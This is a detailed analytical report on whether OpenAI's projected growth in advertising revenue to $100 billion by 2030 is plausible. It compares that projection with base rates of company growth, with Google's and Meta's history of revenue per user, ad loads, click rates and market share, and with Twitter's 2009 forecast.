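FutureSearch also found that the time companies need to grow from $1 billion to $100 billion in revenue has fallen by roughly 40% per decade. If that trend continued, a company starting now would get there faster than ByteDance did. But the trend is based on a handful of very successful companies in different businesses, and inflation accounts for some of it. It also measures total revenue rather than advertising revenue, so Amazon's 18 years mostly reflect the growth of its retail business.

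The research group Epoch AI made a similar comparison for OpenAI's total revenue, which OpenAI then forecast would grow from $13 billion in 2025 to $100 billion by 2028 or 2029. The Decoder's *OpenAI needs new scaling laws* reports that Epoch found only seven American companies in fifty years that had grown from $10 billion to $100 billion in revenue within a decade. Tesla and Meta were the fastest, at seven years each, and Google took ten. Other companies, such as the vaccine maker Moderna, reached $10 billion quickly but had yet to pass $40 billion.

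OpenAI projects that its advertising revenue will grow from $11 billion to $100 billion in three years. By Epoch's count, advertising revenue alone would have to grow more than twice as fast as any American company's total revenue had grown over a similar range.

AI companies have since grown so quickly that these records look less like limits. Epoch's *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reported in August 2026 that OpenAI's total annualised run rate had risen from $13 billion to over $40 billion in a year. According to *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’* (Dina, 2026), it was nearing $50 billion in September, and OpenAI expected $70 billion by the end of the year. Revenue was below the company's own expectations in late November, but $100 billion by 2028 no longer seems far-fetched.

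Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has grown even faster. Its revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, about 13.5 times its revenue of $1.2 billion in the first half of 2025, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026). Its revenue in the third quarter alone was $16.8 billion, according to *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports* (Dina, 2026).

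Anthropic's run rate grew ninefold in ten months, from $9 billion at the end of 2025 (You and Bye) to about $81 billion on 31 October 2026 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*, 2026). OpenAI projects that its advertising revenue will grow ninefold over the three years after 2027. Run rates exaggerate the comparison somewhat, but the half-year figures show that a company can grow much faster than 151% a year from a base of over $1 billion.

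Anthropic's growth is weaker evidence about advertising. You and Bye suggested that coding agents, programs that write software with little supervision, may have caused a temporary surge in the two companies' revenue. Businesses that find such a tool useful can increase their spending on it very quickly, and Nolan reported that five customers provided about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue. Advertising growth depends on many more buyers and how many ads people will look at and act on. A better model might help ChatGPT choose ads, but not necessarily give advertisers more money to spend.

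You and Bye also noted that Anthropic counts the full price of sales made through cloud companies, while OpenAI counts only its own share, which makes Anthropic look larger. They expected both companies' annual growth to slow eventually, from tripling to doubling, then to 50%, and finally to the 20–30% typical of mature technology companies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found that Anthropic's growth had already slowed in the third quarter, though he thought it was probably picking up again.

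### How often companies grow this fast

A base rate shows how often something happened across a whole group, whereas looking only at famous successes can make rapid growth seem more common than it is. *The Base Rate Book* (Mauboussin, Callahan and Majd, 2016) compiles base rates of company growth because executives and investors tend to rely on the details of the case in front of them, which it calls the "inside view". It recommends combining this with the "outside view", the record of similar cases.

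Its sales figures cover the world's 1,000 largest companies by stock market value since 1950. According to TheFinance.sg, only 18.1% of the companies that started with less than $325 million of revenue, in 2015 dollars, grew by more than 20% a year for ten years. Ten years of 20% growth multiplies revenue by about six. OpenAI would start with several times as much revenue as those companies and multiply it by 40 in less than half the time.

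These base rates show that the growth OpenAI projects would be highly unusual, but they can't give it a precise probability. They describe whole companies, many in industries such as manufacturing, where growth requires new factories. OpenAI is adding a line of business to a product that already has around a billion users, and it needs to sustain the growth for only four years. The textbook chapter *Forecasting Growth* notes that few firms sustain exceptional growth for more than five years, which doesn't rule out a shorter period of fast growth.

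Analysts who have studied OpenAI's advertising in detail also disagree with one another. In July 2026, New Street Research projected that OpenAI's advertising could bring in more than $100 billion a year in less than four years, according to MediaPost's *How Do You Top $100B In Ad Revenue* (2026). The same month, TechSpot's *OpenAI's ambitious ad revenue goals look like AI-generated money, analysis says* (2026) described an EMARKETER analysis that cast serious doubt on the company's targets.

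Twitter once made a similar forecast. In July 2009 the website TechCrunch published internal Twitter documents that a hacker had taken. Twitter had no revenue at the time, as Shambora (2009) pointed out in Fortune, but its audience was large and growing fast. According to Reuters, Twitter hoped to have $1.54 billion of revenue, 1 billion users and 5,200 employees by the end of 2013. It expected its first $400,000 in the third quarter of 2009, and a run rate of $140 million by the end of 2010.

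According to Twitter's later accounts, its 2013 revenue was $665 million, 43% of the $1.54 billion it had forecast, and it had about 241 million monthly users, less than a quarter of the number it had hoped for. Annual revenue passed $1.54 billion in 2015, two years late. The run rate at the end of 2010 was almost certainly well below the forecast $140 million, since revenue for the whole of 2011 was only $106 million.

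The sceptics of 2009 were also partly wrong. VentureBeat's *Will Twitter really make $1.54 billion in 2013* called projections that far ahead "not particularly useful" and quoted Josh Stein, a venture investor, who thought even going from zero to $100 million was probably a stretch. Twitter reached $100 million within about two years.

If OpenAI also reached 43% of its forecast, it would earn $43 billion from ads in 2030. That would be a large miss, but its ad revenue would still have grown 104% a year from $2.5 billion, much faster than Google's or Meta's grew from a similar amount. There is no reason to expect the same percentage, however. Twitter made its forecast before it had sold any ads, while OpenAI had two months of sales and could learn from two decades of other companies' online advertising. But Twitter's target was less than a sixtieth of OpenAI's, and its forecast was internal,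 while OpenAI's was presented to investors. Twitter's forecast is well known only because somebody stole it, and one case can't show how often companies meet such forecasts.

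## Advertising revenue per user and how it was raised

Annual advertising revenue is the number of users times the revenue per user, which is the number of ads each user sees in a year times the price of each ad. For example, a user who sees 1,000 ads a year at $20 per thousand views brings in $20.

OpenAI expects its weekly users to triple by 2030, so revenue per user would have to grow about thirteenfold for advertising revenue to grow fortyfold. Meta's revenue per user grew about eightfold in the 11 years after 2012. At 2026 prices, even an ad under every ChatGPT answer would probably not earn enough to reach fortyfold growth, so OpenAI also needs each ad to become more valuable. So far, visits from ChatGPT ads seem to be worth less to advertisers than visits from Google's search ads.

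### How Google raised it

Google's first big gain came from how it chose ads. Overture, the leading seller of search ads in 2002, gave the top place to the highest bidder. Google's pay-per-click auction also took into account how often people clicked each ad, much as ChatGPT's does now, and so earned more from each search. Google later added each ad's relevance and the quality of the advertiser's website to the calculation.

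From 2003, Google could sell more ads without adding any to its own pages by placing them on partner sites, although it paid most of that revenue to the partners. Smartphones then brought more searches, but ads on them sold for less. In the years after 2011, the number of paid clicks grew quickly while the average price per click fell. In 2013 Google merged bidding for phones and computers, so that advertisers bought ads on both by default.

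Google also introduced more valuable ads. In 2012 it began charging American shops for listings in its product search, which had been free until then. These shopping ads include a photo and a price, so people who click already know what the product costs. In 2016 Google raised the maximum number of text ads above its desktop results from three to four and removed the text ads at the side.

Google does not publish its revenue per user, but total spending on search ads gives a rough idea of what searches are worth. *Adaptive Ad Load Design for Sponsored Search Markets* (Rashid and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) cites an industry figure of $114.2 billion for American advertisers' spending on search ads in 2025, which is about $335 for every person in the country. So in a rich country, people who type in what they want can be worth far more than $60 a year to advertisers.

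### How Meta raised it

Meta's early ads were small boxes at the side of the page. In 2012 it began putting ads in the news feed, the stream of posts that people came to read, first on computers and then on phones. In its prospectus that year, Meta warned investors that it earned no significant revenue from phones. By the last quarter of 2013, more than half of its advertising revenue came from phones. Instagram began showing ads that year, which gave Meta a second feed where it could sell space to the same advertisers.

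Meta also became better at finding likely buyers. Advertisers could upload lists of their customers, ask Meta to show ads to similar people, and put code on their websites that reported purchases back to Meta. Meta could then show ads to the people most likely to buy, rather than those most likely to watch or click. This raises prices, because an advertiser that makes $40 of profit, before ad costs, from a thousand views can pay up to $40 for them.

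Building such a system takes time. Meta took three years to launch an ad product and another six to mature it, according to *OpenAI Is Opening Up Advertising. Marketers Have Been Ready for Months*, an opinion piece in destinationCRM. After Apple restricted tracking on iPhones in 2021, Meta spent two years rebuilding its targeting.

Meta's annual reports state how much the number of ads and their average price changed each year.

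| Year | Ads shown | Average price per ad | Advertising revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | −40% | +173% | +65% |
| 2015 | −38% | +140% | +49% |
| 2016 | +50% | +5% | +57% |
| 2017 | +15% | +29% | +49% |
| 2018 | +22% | +13% | +38% |
| 2019 | +33% | −5% | +27% |
| 2020 | +34% | −10% | +21% |
| 2021 | +10% | +24% | +37% |
| 2022 | +18% | −16% | −1% |
| 2023 | +28% | −9% | +16% |
| 2024 | +11% | +10% | +22% |
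| 2025 | +12% | +9% | +22% |

Meta's advertising revenue grew almost entirely through higher average prices in 2014 and 2015, and mostly through more ads afterwards. Over those first two years, the average price per ad rose more than sixfold while the number of ads fell by almost two thirds. People were moving to phones, which showed fewer ads than computers, and Meta had replaced many of the small side ads with fewer, larger ones. Much of the price increase therefore came from a better kind of ad rather than a higher price for the same ad. Between 2015 and 2025, the number of ads rose almost eightfold, helped by more users, Instagram and short videos, and the average price rose by about half.

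Revenue per monthly Facebook user rose from $5.32 in 2012 to $15.98 in 2016 and $44.60 in 2023, an average of about 21% a year. These figures include Instagram's revenue but don't count people who use only Instagram, and they also include a little revenue from sources other than ads. The regional figures, which Meta stopped publishing after 2023, vary greatly. The table compares the last quarters of 2012 and 2023.

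| Revenue per monthly user | Late 2012 | Late 2023 | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States and Canada | $4.08 | $68.44 | 17 |
| Europe | $1.71 | $23.14 | 14 |
| Asia-Pacific | $0.69 | $5.52 | 8 |
| Rest of the world | $0.56 | $5.50 | 10 |
| Worldwide | $1.54 | $13.12 | 9 |

Meta's average revenue per user grew about half as much worldwide as in the United States and Canada, because most new users lived in places where Meta earns much less per user. If OpenAI triples its audience, the new users will hold down its average in the same way, since few of them are likely to be American.

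### OpenAI's figures per user

OpenAI expects average advertising revenue per user of $3.50 in 2026, $12 in 2027 and nearly $60 in 2030, according to a summary of the reported forecast in the Shopifreaks newsletter, *OpenAI projects its advertising business will hit $102B in revenue by 2030* (2026). The newsletter says the 2030 figure matches what Meta now earns per user, which Mobile Dev Memo put at $57.03 for 2025.

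The projected $60 per user doesn't fit the forecast of 2.75 billion weekly users. That many users at $60 each would bring in $165 billion of advertising revenue, not the projected $100 billion, which works out to about $36 per user. The next table divides the projected revenue by the projected revenue per user to show how many users OpenAI seems to have counted.

| | 2026 | 2027 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
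| Advertising revenue | $2.4–2.5 billion | $11 billion | $100–102 billion |
| Revenue per user | $3.50 | $12 | nearly $60 |
| Users this implies | 0.7 billion | 0.9 billion | 1.7 billion |
| Weekly users | 0.92 billion (April) | – | 2.75 billion |

OpenAI may have counted daily users, as Meta does. Meta calculates its $57.03 by dividing its apps' revenue by the roughly 3.5 billion people who use at least one of them on an average day. If OpenAI did the same, about three quarters of its weekly users would use its products on an average day in 2026, and about three fifths in 2030. OpenAI would have a good reason to use Meta's measure if it wants investors to compare the two companies.

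OpenAI may instead have counted only people who can see ads, which would exclude most subscribers, children and anyone in a country without ads. This is harder to reconcile with the 2026 figure of $3.50 per user, which implies an average of about 700 million users over the year, even though ads began in a single country in February. It would not easily explain the 2030 figure either, because OpenAI expected 220 million paying subscribers by then, and excluding all of them would still leave 2.5 billion people.

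The 2.75 billion could also be a year-end figure, but if users grew steadily, the average for the year would still be about 2.4 billion. Or the figures may come from different versions of the forecast, since Axios reported the weekly users and other outlets reported the revenue per user, but nothing published so far shows which explanation is correct.

If the $60 is per daily user, OpenAI would earn slightly more than the roughly $57 per daily user that Meta earned in 2025. If the right figure is $36 per weekly user, OpenAI would need to earn 64% to 80% as much per user as Meta did, within five years of its first ad. That range is an estimate, because Meta doesn't publish a weekly count. In December 2023 it had 3.19 billion daily and 3.98 billion monthly users. If the ratio was the same in 2025, Meta earned about $46 per monthly user that year, and its revenue per weekly user was between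 $46 and $57.

### Seufert's model

In April 2026, Eric Seufert, the analyst behind Mobile Dev Memo, estimated what OpenAI would need to earn per user in each region. He assumed that the United States and Canada would have 10% of weekly users in 2030, Europe 20%, Asia-Pacific 42% and the rest of the world 28%. At the time, the United States alone had about 15% of ChatGPT's users. He then estimated Meta's revenue per user in each region and scaled those amounts until the average reached $60.

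We can repeat the exercise with the regional figures Meta published for late 2023, using both possible averages.

| Region | Users in 2030 | Needed for a $36 average | Needed for a $60 average |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States and Canada | 275 million | $162 | $268 |
| Europe | 550 million | $55 | $91 |
| Asia-Pacific | 1,155 million | $13 | $22 |
| Rest of the world | 770 million | $13 | $22 |

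Americans and Canadians would bring in about 45% of OpenAI's advertising revenue, despite being a tenth of its users. Meta earned about $227 from each monthly Facebook user in the US and Canada in 2023. To average $60 across all its users, OpenAI would have to earn almost a fifth more than that from each American and Canadian user. To average $36, it would need only about 70% as much as Meta earned. The $36 average is much more plausible, and it would produce the projected $100 billion.

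Raising revenue per user from $3.50 to $60 in the four years to 2030 takes growth of 103% a year, not the 151% Seufert gave, which is the growth rate of total advertising revenue. Weekly users would grow by about 31% a year. Together, these two rates would multiply revenue by 51, from $3.2 billion to $165 billion, so the inconsistency in OpenAI's figures carries over into his model. His main conclusion, that revenue per user has to grow far faster than the audience, still holds. Revenue per user would have to grow by about 91% a year even if we start from $2.5 billion spread over 920 million people and end at $36 per user.

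Seufert expected most of that growth to come from finding likely buyers rather than from charging by the view. He said he would become sceptical if OpenAI did not add targeting based on purchases and much better measurement within six to twelve months. In June, well within that period, OpenAI introduced campaigns optimised for purchases, but advertisers still found the measurement lacking in September.

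### How many ads it would take

OpenAI reported that people sent ChatGPT about 18 billion messages a week in July 2025, when it had 700 million weekly users. That is about 26 messages each per week, or 1,340 a year. If usage per person stayed the same and each answer carried at most one ad, OpenAI would need these prices per thousand views to reach the two possible averages for 2030:

| Share of answers with an ad | $36 per user | $60 per user |
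|---|---|---|
| 26% | $104 | $172 |
| 50% | $54 | $90 |
| 100% | $27 | $45 |

The 26% in the first row is the ad load that Similarweb's *How ChatGPT Ads Are Reshaping Paid Search* measured on American desktop computers in June 2026, up from 14% in May. Similarweb, which estimates web traffic from a panel of users, also found that people clicked 0.50% of the ads. At $4 a click, OpenAI earns $20 per thousand views. At that rate, OpenAI would earn about $27 per user if it showed an ad under every answer in the world, which is less than even the lower target.

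This estimate is rough. The 1,340 messages include those of subscribers who see no ads and probably use ChatGPT more than most people. The calculation also applies American prices to the whole world, which overstates revenue. On the other hand, usage per person could grow, and OpenAI could show several ads at once. At an ad load of 26%, the calculation gives about $7 a year per user. The actual figure was lower. Dividing the $3 billion run rate that EconoTimes reported for early December by 1.2 billion weekly users gives $2.50 per user. Before the holiday shopping season, the run rate was $2 billion, or about $1.70 per user.

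The ad load is uncertain because OpenAI publishes no record of the ads it shows. PPC Land's *Similarweb opens AI ad data* (2026) compared Similarweb's numbers with those of Adthena, a rival tracker. Adthena found ads in 24.7% of American responses in July, close to Similarweb's figure. But it had found none in 169,560 British results in June, the month ads started there. Adthena has not publicly reconciled the two results.

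Trackers that submit test prompts can miss ads that depend on a longer conversation. Similarweb's panel records real chats but may not represent all users. Seer Interactive's *Our Early View of ChatGPT Ads* reported ads in seven out of ten responses to the prompts the agency tracks, which are likely to be more commercial than most.

OpenAI can't easily grow by raising ad prices, as Meta did in 2014 and 2015. Meta started with cheap ads at the side of the page, while ChatGPT's launch price of $60 per thousand views was about three times what Meta charged, according to Similarweb. Even after ChatGPT's price fell in April, it was at least as high as Meta's. OpenAI would therefore need either many more ads or prices closer to those of search ads.

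### Whether stated intent makes ads worth more

The case for higher prices rests on people telling ChatGPT what they want, which OpenAI's system is built to use. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) summarised OpenAI's October account of how it selects ads. Software first turns the conversation into search queries and embeddings (lists of numbers that represent its meaning), then looks for ads with similar embeddings. A language model also reads the conversation and suggests ads. The system then checks whether each ad is eligible, relevant and likely to interest the user, and whether the advertiser has budget left. An auction tool, not the language model, sets the placement and the price.

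At the end, the system can still drop an ad that seems inappropriate or arrives too late. It often waits before showing one, and Similarweb found that 66% of ads appeared after the second prompt or later. For some leading advertisers, the typical ad moved from the seventh or eighth turn of a conversation to between the 14th and the 22nd by early June, according to PYMNTS's *83% of ChatGPT Ad Triggers Don't Exist in Traditional Search*. Waiting should improve the match because the user has explained more by then, but it also leaves short conversations without ads.

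Many ChatGPT conversations contain little intent to buy anything. *ChatGPT Referrals to E-Commerce Websites*, a study in *Marketing Science*, cites a figure that only 2.1% of conversations involve products people can purchase. That figure may leave out software and business services, which eight of the ten largest advertisers in Similarweb's June data sold. But about a quarter of American responses carry ads, so most ads probably appear in conversations that aren't about something to buy. AdExchanger's *ChatGPT Ads Hit A $1 Billion Run Rate* gave the example of someone who asks how to structure a résumé and sees an ad for Canva, a design tool.

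Click rates on ChatGPT ads have been low from the start. In March, one of Adthena's clients had a rate of 0.91%, compared with a 6.4% benchmark for Google search ads in the same sector (Campaign Asia, *‘Still finding its feet’*). Similarweb figures published in early May showed an average of 0.68%, and 1.57% for the best brands (Search Engine Roundtable, *Similarweb Data*, 2026). The average fell to 0.50% in June as the number of ads grew. In September, *ChatGPT Ad CTR Topped 1% In 4 Markets, Not In The U.S* (Southern, 2026) reported that the rate exceeded 1% in four countries, but not in the United States, where ads earn the most.

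Similarweb argued that the comparison with search is unfair because a ChatGPT ad can influence a decision that continues after the ad appears. That may well be true, but advertisers who pay by the click don't pay for that influence. If clicks cost the same on both, a Google search ad with a 6.4% click rate earns almost 13 times as much per view as a ChatGPT ad with a 0.50% rate. ChatGPT's rate is still higher than that of ordinary banner ads, which Similarweb put at about 0.35%.

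ChatGPT could make up for this if each click were worth more, but prices varied too widely to tell whether it was. *6 Months Into ChatGPT Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) found that advertisers were paying between $3 and $22 a click after six months, and OpenAI had published no benchmarks to explain the gap. Stacked Marketer's *ChatGPT Ads underdeliver, OpenAI’s ad revenue doesn’t, and Claude has a twin* (2026) reported that one agency paid about $7 a click and got a click rate of 0.6%, compared with its usual 2%. The agency therefore paid about $42 per thousand views, a high price unless the visitors buy.

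ChatGPT ads mostly seem not to perform well for advertisers. The most direct evidence, at least for the comparison with search, is Southern's *Google Search Ad Visits Out-Earned ChatGPT Ads In U.S* (2026), which reported in November that American visits from ChatGPT ads brought advertisers a fraction of the revenue per visit that paid search did, and that most advertisers saw no sales from them. MediaPost's *Data Reveals ChatGPT Ads Not Performing* (2026) had already reported in August that many agencies were not getting the results they expected.

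OpenAI's own examples are more encouraging. In August, it described an online shop that took in three times what it spent on ads over 28 days, and a partner that found more than 80% of its visitors from ChatGPT ads were new customers. But OpenAI could choose from tens of thousands of advertisers, some of which were bound to do well. A threefold return also loses money for a shop whose profit margin before advertising is below a third.

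Studies of unpaid links from ChatGPT are sometimes more favourable, but people who follow those links are acting on ChatGPT's recommendation, which advertisers can't buy. The Marketing Science study cites an estimate that a visit from a chatbot is worth 4.4 times as much as one from an ordinary search result, along with contrary evidence.

### What advertisers cannot yet measure

Some of the poor results may come from sales that advertisers fail to trace to the ads. Someone might see an ad in ChatGPT and go straight to the company's website a month later. Lifesight, a measurement company that also advertises on ChatGPT, told AdExchanger that people who research a brand on ChatGPT without seeing an ad often visit the brand's site weeks or months later. Lifesight needs about six months of data to estimate whether ads have the same effect, and expected ad spending to stay in "test" budgets until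 then.

Advertisers also complained to AdExchanger about limited purchase tracking, a lack of data on competitors, and vague instructions for describing the conversations they wanted to target. A buyer said in eMarketer's *ChatGPT advertisers push for prompt-level reporting and stronger placement insights* that advertisers can't see what users asked when an ad appeared. OpenAI could provide that information only by loosening its promise to keep conversations private, so it may never provide it fully.

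OpenAI has been closing other gaps. In June, an Australian agency said in AdNews' *Advertisers say ChatGPT Ads have closed the measurement gap* that it could now track views, clicks and purchases well enough to make a solid case to clients. In October, OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) announced more measurement tools and partnerships, along with a larger visual ad that can appear while ChatGPT generates an image. The trade magazine Digiday noted that Google and Meta took years to earn advertisers' trust in their numbers.

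Better measurement raises ad prices only if it reveals sales that advertisers had missed. If it confirms that the ads produced few sales, advertisers will bid less. *ChatGPT Ads Are Growing Fast* (Osmundson, 2026) advised advertisers in November to judge the ads by sales and serious enquiries, because cheap clicks can be misleading.

### How many ads users will accept

Showing more ads could drive people away, and revenue also depends on the number of users. EMARKETER cited an Ipsos poll in which 63% of consumers agreed that ads make them trust AI answers less, and 24% disagreed. It also cited a Forrester survey in which 83% of online adults said they would keep using free AI tools that introduced ads, while 6% would pay to avoid them. These results are compatible, since people keep using many services they distrust. Neither survey shows whether people would use ChatGPT less often, or turn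 to a rival for the questions that matter most to advertisers.

OpenAI says ads have done no harm so far. In March it reported that ads had not affected its measures of trust and that few users dismissed them. In June, according to the agency Noble Studios, OpenAI's advertising executive David Dugan told an industry festival that the dismissal rate had halved since launch and that ads had not measurably changed how people use the app. At the end of August the company said its measures of trust and relevance were still strong.

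OpenAI has not published the data behind these figures and has an obvious interest in the results. At the time of the March statement, only some Americans saw ads. The dismissal rate could have fallen because the ads became more relevant or because people learned to ignore them. The second explanation would fit the click rate, which fell over part of the same period. Similarweb's finding that 65% of sessions continue after an ad is also hard to interpret without an estimate of how many would have continued anyway.

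An experiment can separate these effects by showing different numbers of ads to randomly chosen users. Rashid and Yoganarasimhan ran one for 66 days on an Android app store in Asia, with more than 5 million users. Half of them saw the usual single ad above their search results, and the rest saw between two and six. Showing six ads instead of one raised revenue per user by 43%, but it also reduced the number of apps people installed by up to 5% and daily engagement by up to 2.2%. Engagement kept declining during the experiment among people who saw four or more ads.

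The revenue result may matter more for OpenAI than the loss of users. Six times as many ads brought in less than one and a half times as much revenue. For searches where ads rarely led to an install, extra ads brought in no additional revenue. If ChatGPT similarly leaves out ads when it has no relevant ones, showing ads under four times as many answers would bring in much less than four times the revenue. The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space* suggests that OpenAI was already short of suitable ads rather than places to put them.

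In the experiment, the trade-off was smaller when an algorithm chose the number of ads for each search. The algorithm showed 3.1 ads on average, earned about as much as always showing five, and led to around 3% more installs. ChatGPT already varies its ads by conversation, so it may be getting some of this benefit.

The app store is limited evidence about chatbots because it had more than 70% of its market, so its users had few alternatives, and because people looking for an app may mind a sponsored one less than an ad beneath advice about their lives. The paper also cites an experiment on a music streaming service, where heavier ad loads made people listen less and leave more often in the long run. ChatGPT has carried ads for ten months, which may be too short for such effects to appear.

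## The same revenue after adjusting for inflation and market size

A hundred billion dollars will buy less in 2030 than it did in 2018, when Google first earned that much from ads. Adjusting for inflation makes little difference to the comparison, shortening the time Google took to reach the equivalent revenue from 14 years to 12 and leaving Meta's at ten. The growth of the market matters more, because $100 billion was 38% of global digital advertising in 2018 and would be around 9% in 2030.

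Google's share of internet advertising grew faster in its early years than OpenAI projects its own will. But internet advertising was then only a few percent of all advertising. Under its projection, OpenAI's share of all advertising would grow about twice as fast as Google's or Meta's did.

### Constant dollars

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' consumer price index for all urban consumers (CPI-U), the usual measure of American inflation, averaged 251.1 in 2018 and about 322 in 2025, so a 2018 dollar was worth about $1.28 in 2025 prices. Adjusting OpenAI's projected revenue requires an assumption about future inflation. If prices rise by 2.5% a year after 2025, $100 billion in 2030 will be worth $88 billion in 2025 dollars, or about $69 billion in 2018 dollars.

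The next table shows OpenAI's amounts in 2025 dollars and the first full year in which Google and Meta each earned at least as much, also in 2025 dollars.

| OpenAI's projection | In 2025 dollars | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.5 billion (2026) | $2.4 billion | 2003 | 2010 |
| $11 billion (2027) | $10.5 billion | 2006 | 2014 |
| $25 billion (2028) | $23.2 billion | 2007 | 2016 |
| $53 billion (2029) | $48.0 billion | 2011 | 2017 |
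| $100 billion (2030) | $88.4 billion | 2015 | 2020 |
| Total years: 4 | | 12 | 10 |

After the adjustment, Google reaches OpenAI's first amount one year earlier and the last amount three years earlier, so the time between them falls by two years, to 12. Meta reaches both amounts one year earlier, so it still takes ten years. In 2019, Meta was less than 1% short of the last amount, so slightly higher inflation after 2025 would reduce its time to nine years. Treating OpenAI's amounts as already in 2025 dollars also gives 12 years for Google and ten for Meta.

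The index covers what households buy, so it doesn't measure how much the advertising market has grown.

### How large digital advertising was

Each forecaster's published tables cover only part of the period, so the series below joins three of them. The figures up to 2011 come from ZenithOptimedia, a media-buying agency. Those for 2012 to 2019 come from the December 2020 edition of *This Year Next Year*, a forecast by GroupM, the media-buying arm of the advertising group WPP. Those from 2020 onward come from *This Year Next Year* (2025), published under GroupM's new name, WPP Media. Market share is each company's advertising revenue divided by digital advertising in the same year.

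| Year | Digital advertising ($ billion) | Share of all advertising | Google | Google, net | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | about 9 | 3% | 0.7% | 0.7% | – |
| 2002 | about 9 | 3% | 4% | 3% | – |
| 2003 | 11.1 | 3% | 13% | 8% | – |
| 2004 | 13.4 | 4% | 24% | 14% | – |
| 2005 | 19.2 | 5% | 32% | 21% | – |
| 2006 | 26.0 | 6% | 40% | 28% | – |
| 2007 | 33.7 | 8% | 49% | 34% | – |
| 2008 | 50.9 | 10% | 41% | 30% | – |
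| 2009 | 55.4 | 13% | 41% | 30% | 1% |
| 2010 | 62.6 | 14% | 45% | 33% | 3% |
| 2011 | 72.0 | 15% | 51% | 38% | 4% |
| 2012 | 79.4 | 20% | 55% | 41% | 5% |
| 2013 | 94.3 | 22% | 54% | 41% | 7% |
| 2014 | 114.5 | 26% | 52% | 40% | 10% |
| 2015 | 140.9 | 31% | 48% | 38% | 12% |
| 2016 | 170.6 | 35% | 47% | 37% | 16% |
| 2017 | 209.3 | 40% | 46% | 35% | 19% |
| 2018 | 260.5 | 46% | 45% | 34% | 21% |
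| 2019 | 316.9 | 52% | 43% | 33% | 22% |
| 2020 | 386.7 | 62% | 38% | 30% | 22% |
| 2021 | 527.2 | 66% | 40% | 31% | 22% |
| 2022 | 571.4 | 67% | 39% | 31% | 20% |
| 2023 | 646.8 | 70% | 37% | 29% | 20% |
| 2024 | 732.2 | 72% | 36% | 29% | 22% |
| 2025 | 790.0 | 73% | 37% | 30% | 25% |

The figures for 2001 and 2002 are the roughest in the table. ZenithOptimedia put all advertising at $312.6 billion in 2001 and $315.3 billion in 2002, according to The Media Leader's *Worldwide Advertising Forecasts From ZenithOptimedia*. Next TV's *Zenith Sees TV's Share of Ad Dollars Peaking in 2013* reported that the internet's share rose 15 percentage points between 2002 and 2012, to 18%, which implies a share of about 3% in 2002. The table uses 3% for both years.

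Lesprom Network's *ZenithOptimedia forecasts 5.4% adspend growth in 2005* (2005) gave shares of 3.2% for 2003 and 3.6% for 2004. The year labels on its dollar totals are one year too late, as the growth rates printed below them show, and the table corrects for this.

Forecasters disagreed widely in those years. Bizcommunity reported that Initiative, another media agency, expected only $9 billion of internet advertising worldwide in 2004. That figure looks too low, because IAB (2015), the American online advertising trade body, counted $9.6 billion in the United States alone that year.

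The market figures also come from different editions, which are not fully consistent. The 2007 figure is a forecast reported by MediaPost, from an edition that put 2008 at $41.6 billion. A later edition, in The Media Leader's *Global and Regional Advertising Growth Forecasts By Medium*, raised 2008 to $50.9 billion, partly because it converted foreign currencies at 2008 exchange rates, when the dollar was weaker. Raising the 2007 figure in proportion would put that year's market at about $41 billion and Google's share at 40% instead of 49%. The figures for 2010 and 2011 are also forecasts. For 2020, where the series switches from GroupM to WPP Media, WPP Media's figure is 13% above GroupM's earlier one.

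The 2025 figure is probably too low. It dates from June of that year, when WPP Media expected digital advertising to grow by $58 billion, but Google's net advertising revenue and Meta's advertising revenue together grew by $61 billion. WPP Media (2025) later raised its estimate of all advertising in 2025 from $1.08 trillion to $1.14 trillion. If digital advertising remained 73% of that total, Google's share of the digital market was about 35% and Meta's was about 24%.

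### Market share at the same revenue

Google had 24% of digital advertising in 2004, when it first earned more than $2.5 billion from ads. Meta had 4% when it reached that amount. At $11 billion, Google had 40–49% and Meta had 10%; at $25 billion, 45% and 16%; at $53 billion, 52% and 21%; and at $100 billion, 45% and 22%. Meta's shares were smaller because it reached each amount later, in a larger market. OpenAI's $2.5 billion would be about 0.3% of the market in 2026.

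Google's full revenue probably overstates its share because it includes money that belongs to partner sites. The net figure probably understates the share because it also deducts what Google pays browser and phone makers to send it searches. WPP Media's own estimate of Google's 2024 advertising revenue, $224.9 billion, is between the two and gives a share of 31%.

Figures from the research company eMarketer, which uses net revenue, offer a check. The often-quoted shares of about 31% for Google and 20% for Meta are eMarketer's forecasts for 2019. Chain Store Age's *Digital ad spending on track for milestone year* (2019) reports that eMarketer expected $103.73 billion for Google and $67.37 billion for Facebook, out of $333.25 billion in total digital ad spending. eMarketer also expected the market to grow by 17.6% that year, which implies a 2018 market of about $283 billion. Dividing the companies'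 actual 2018 revenue by that amount gives shares of 32% for Google (net) and 19% for Meta.

Statista's *Google's Ad Revenue in Perspective* also puts Google's share at 32% in 2018. The table's 34% and 21% are slightly higher because GroupM's estimate of the market is smaller. In eMarketer's figures, Google's share barely changed from 30.9% in 2016 (Eddy, 2016, *Google and Facebook Lead in Digital Ad Revenue*).

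OpenAI's projected advertising revenue would raise its share of digital advertising from 0.3% to around 9% in 2030, if the market reaches the $1.09 trillion that WPP Media forecast in June 2025. The next table compares that gain with Google's and Meta's gains over four-year periods.

| Four years | Percentage points gained | Revenue added |
|---|---|---|
| Google, 2001–2005 | 31 | $6.0 billion |
| Google, net, 2001–2005 | 20 | $3.9 billion |
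| Google, 2004–2008 | 18 | $18 billion |
| Meta, 2009–2013 | 6 | $6.2 billion |
| Meta, 2011–2015 | 8 | $14 billion |
| Meta, 2013–2017 | 12 | $33 billion |
| OpenAI's projection, 2026–2030 | 9 | $97.5 billion |

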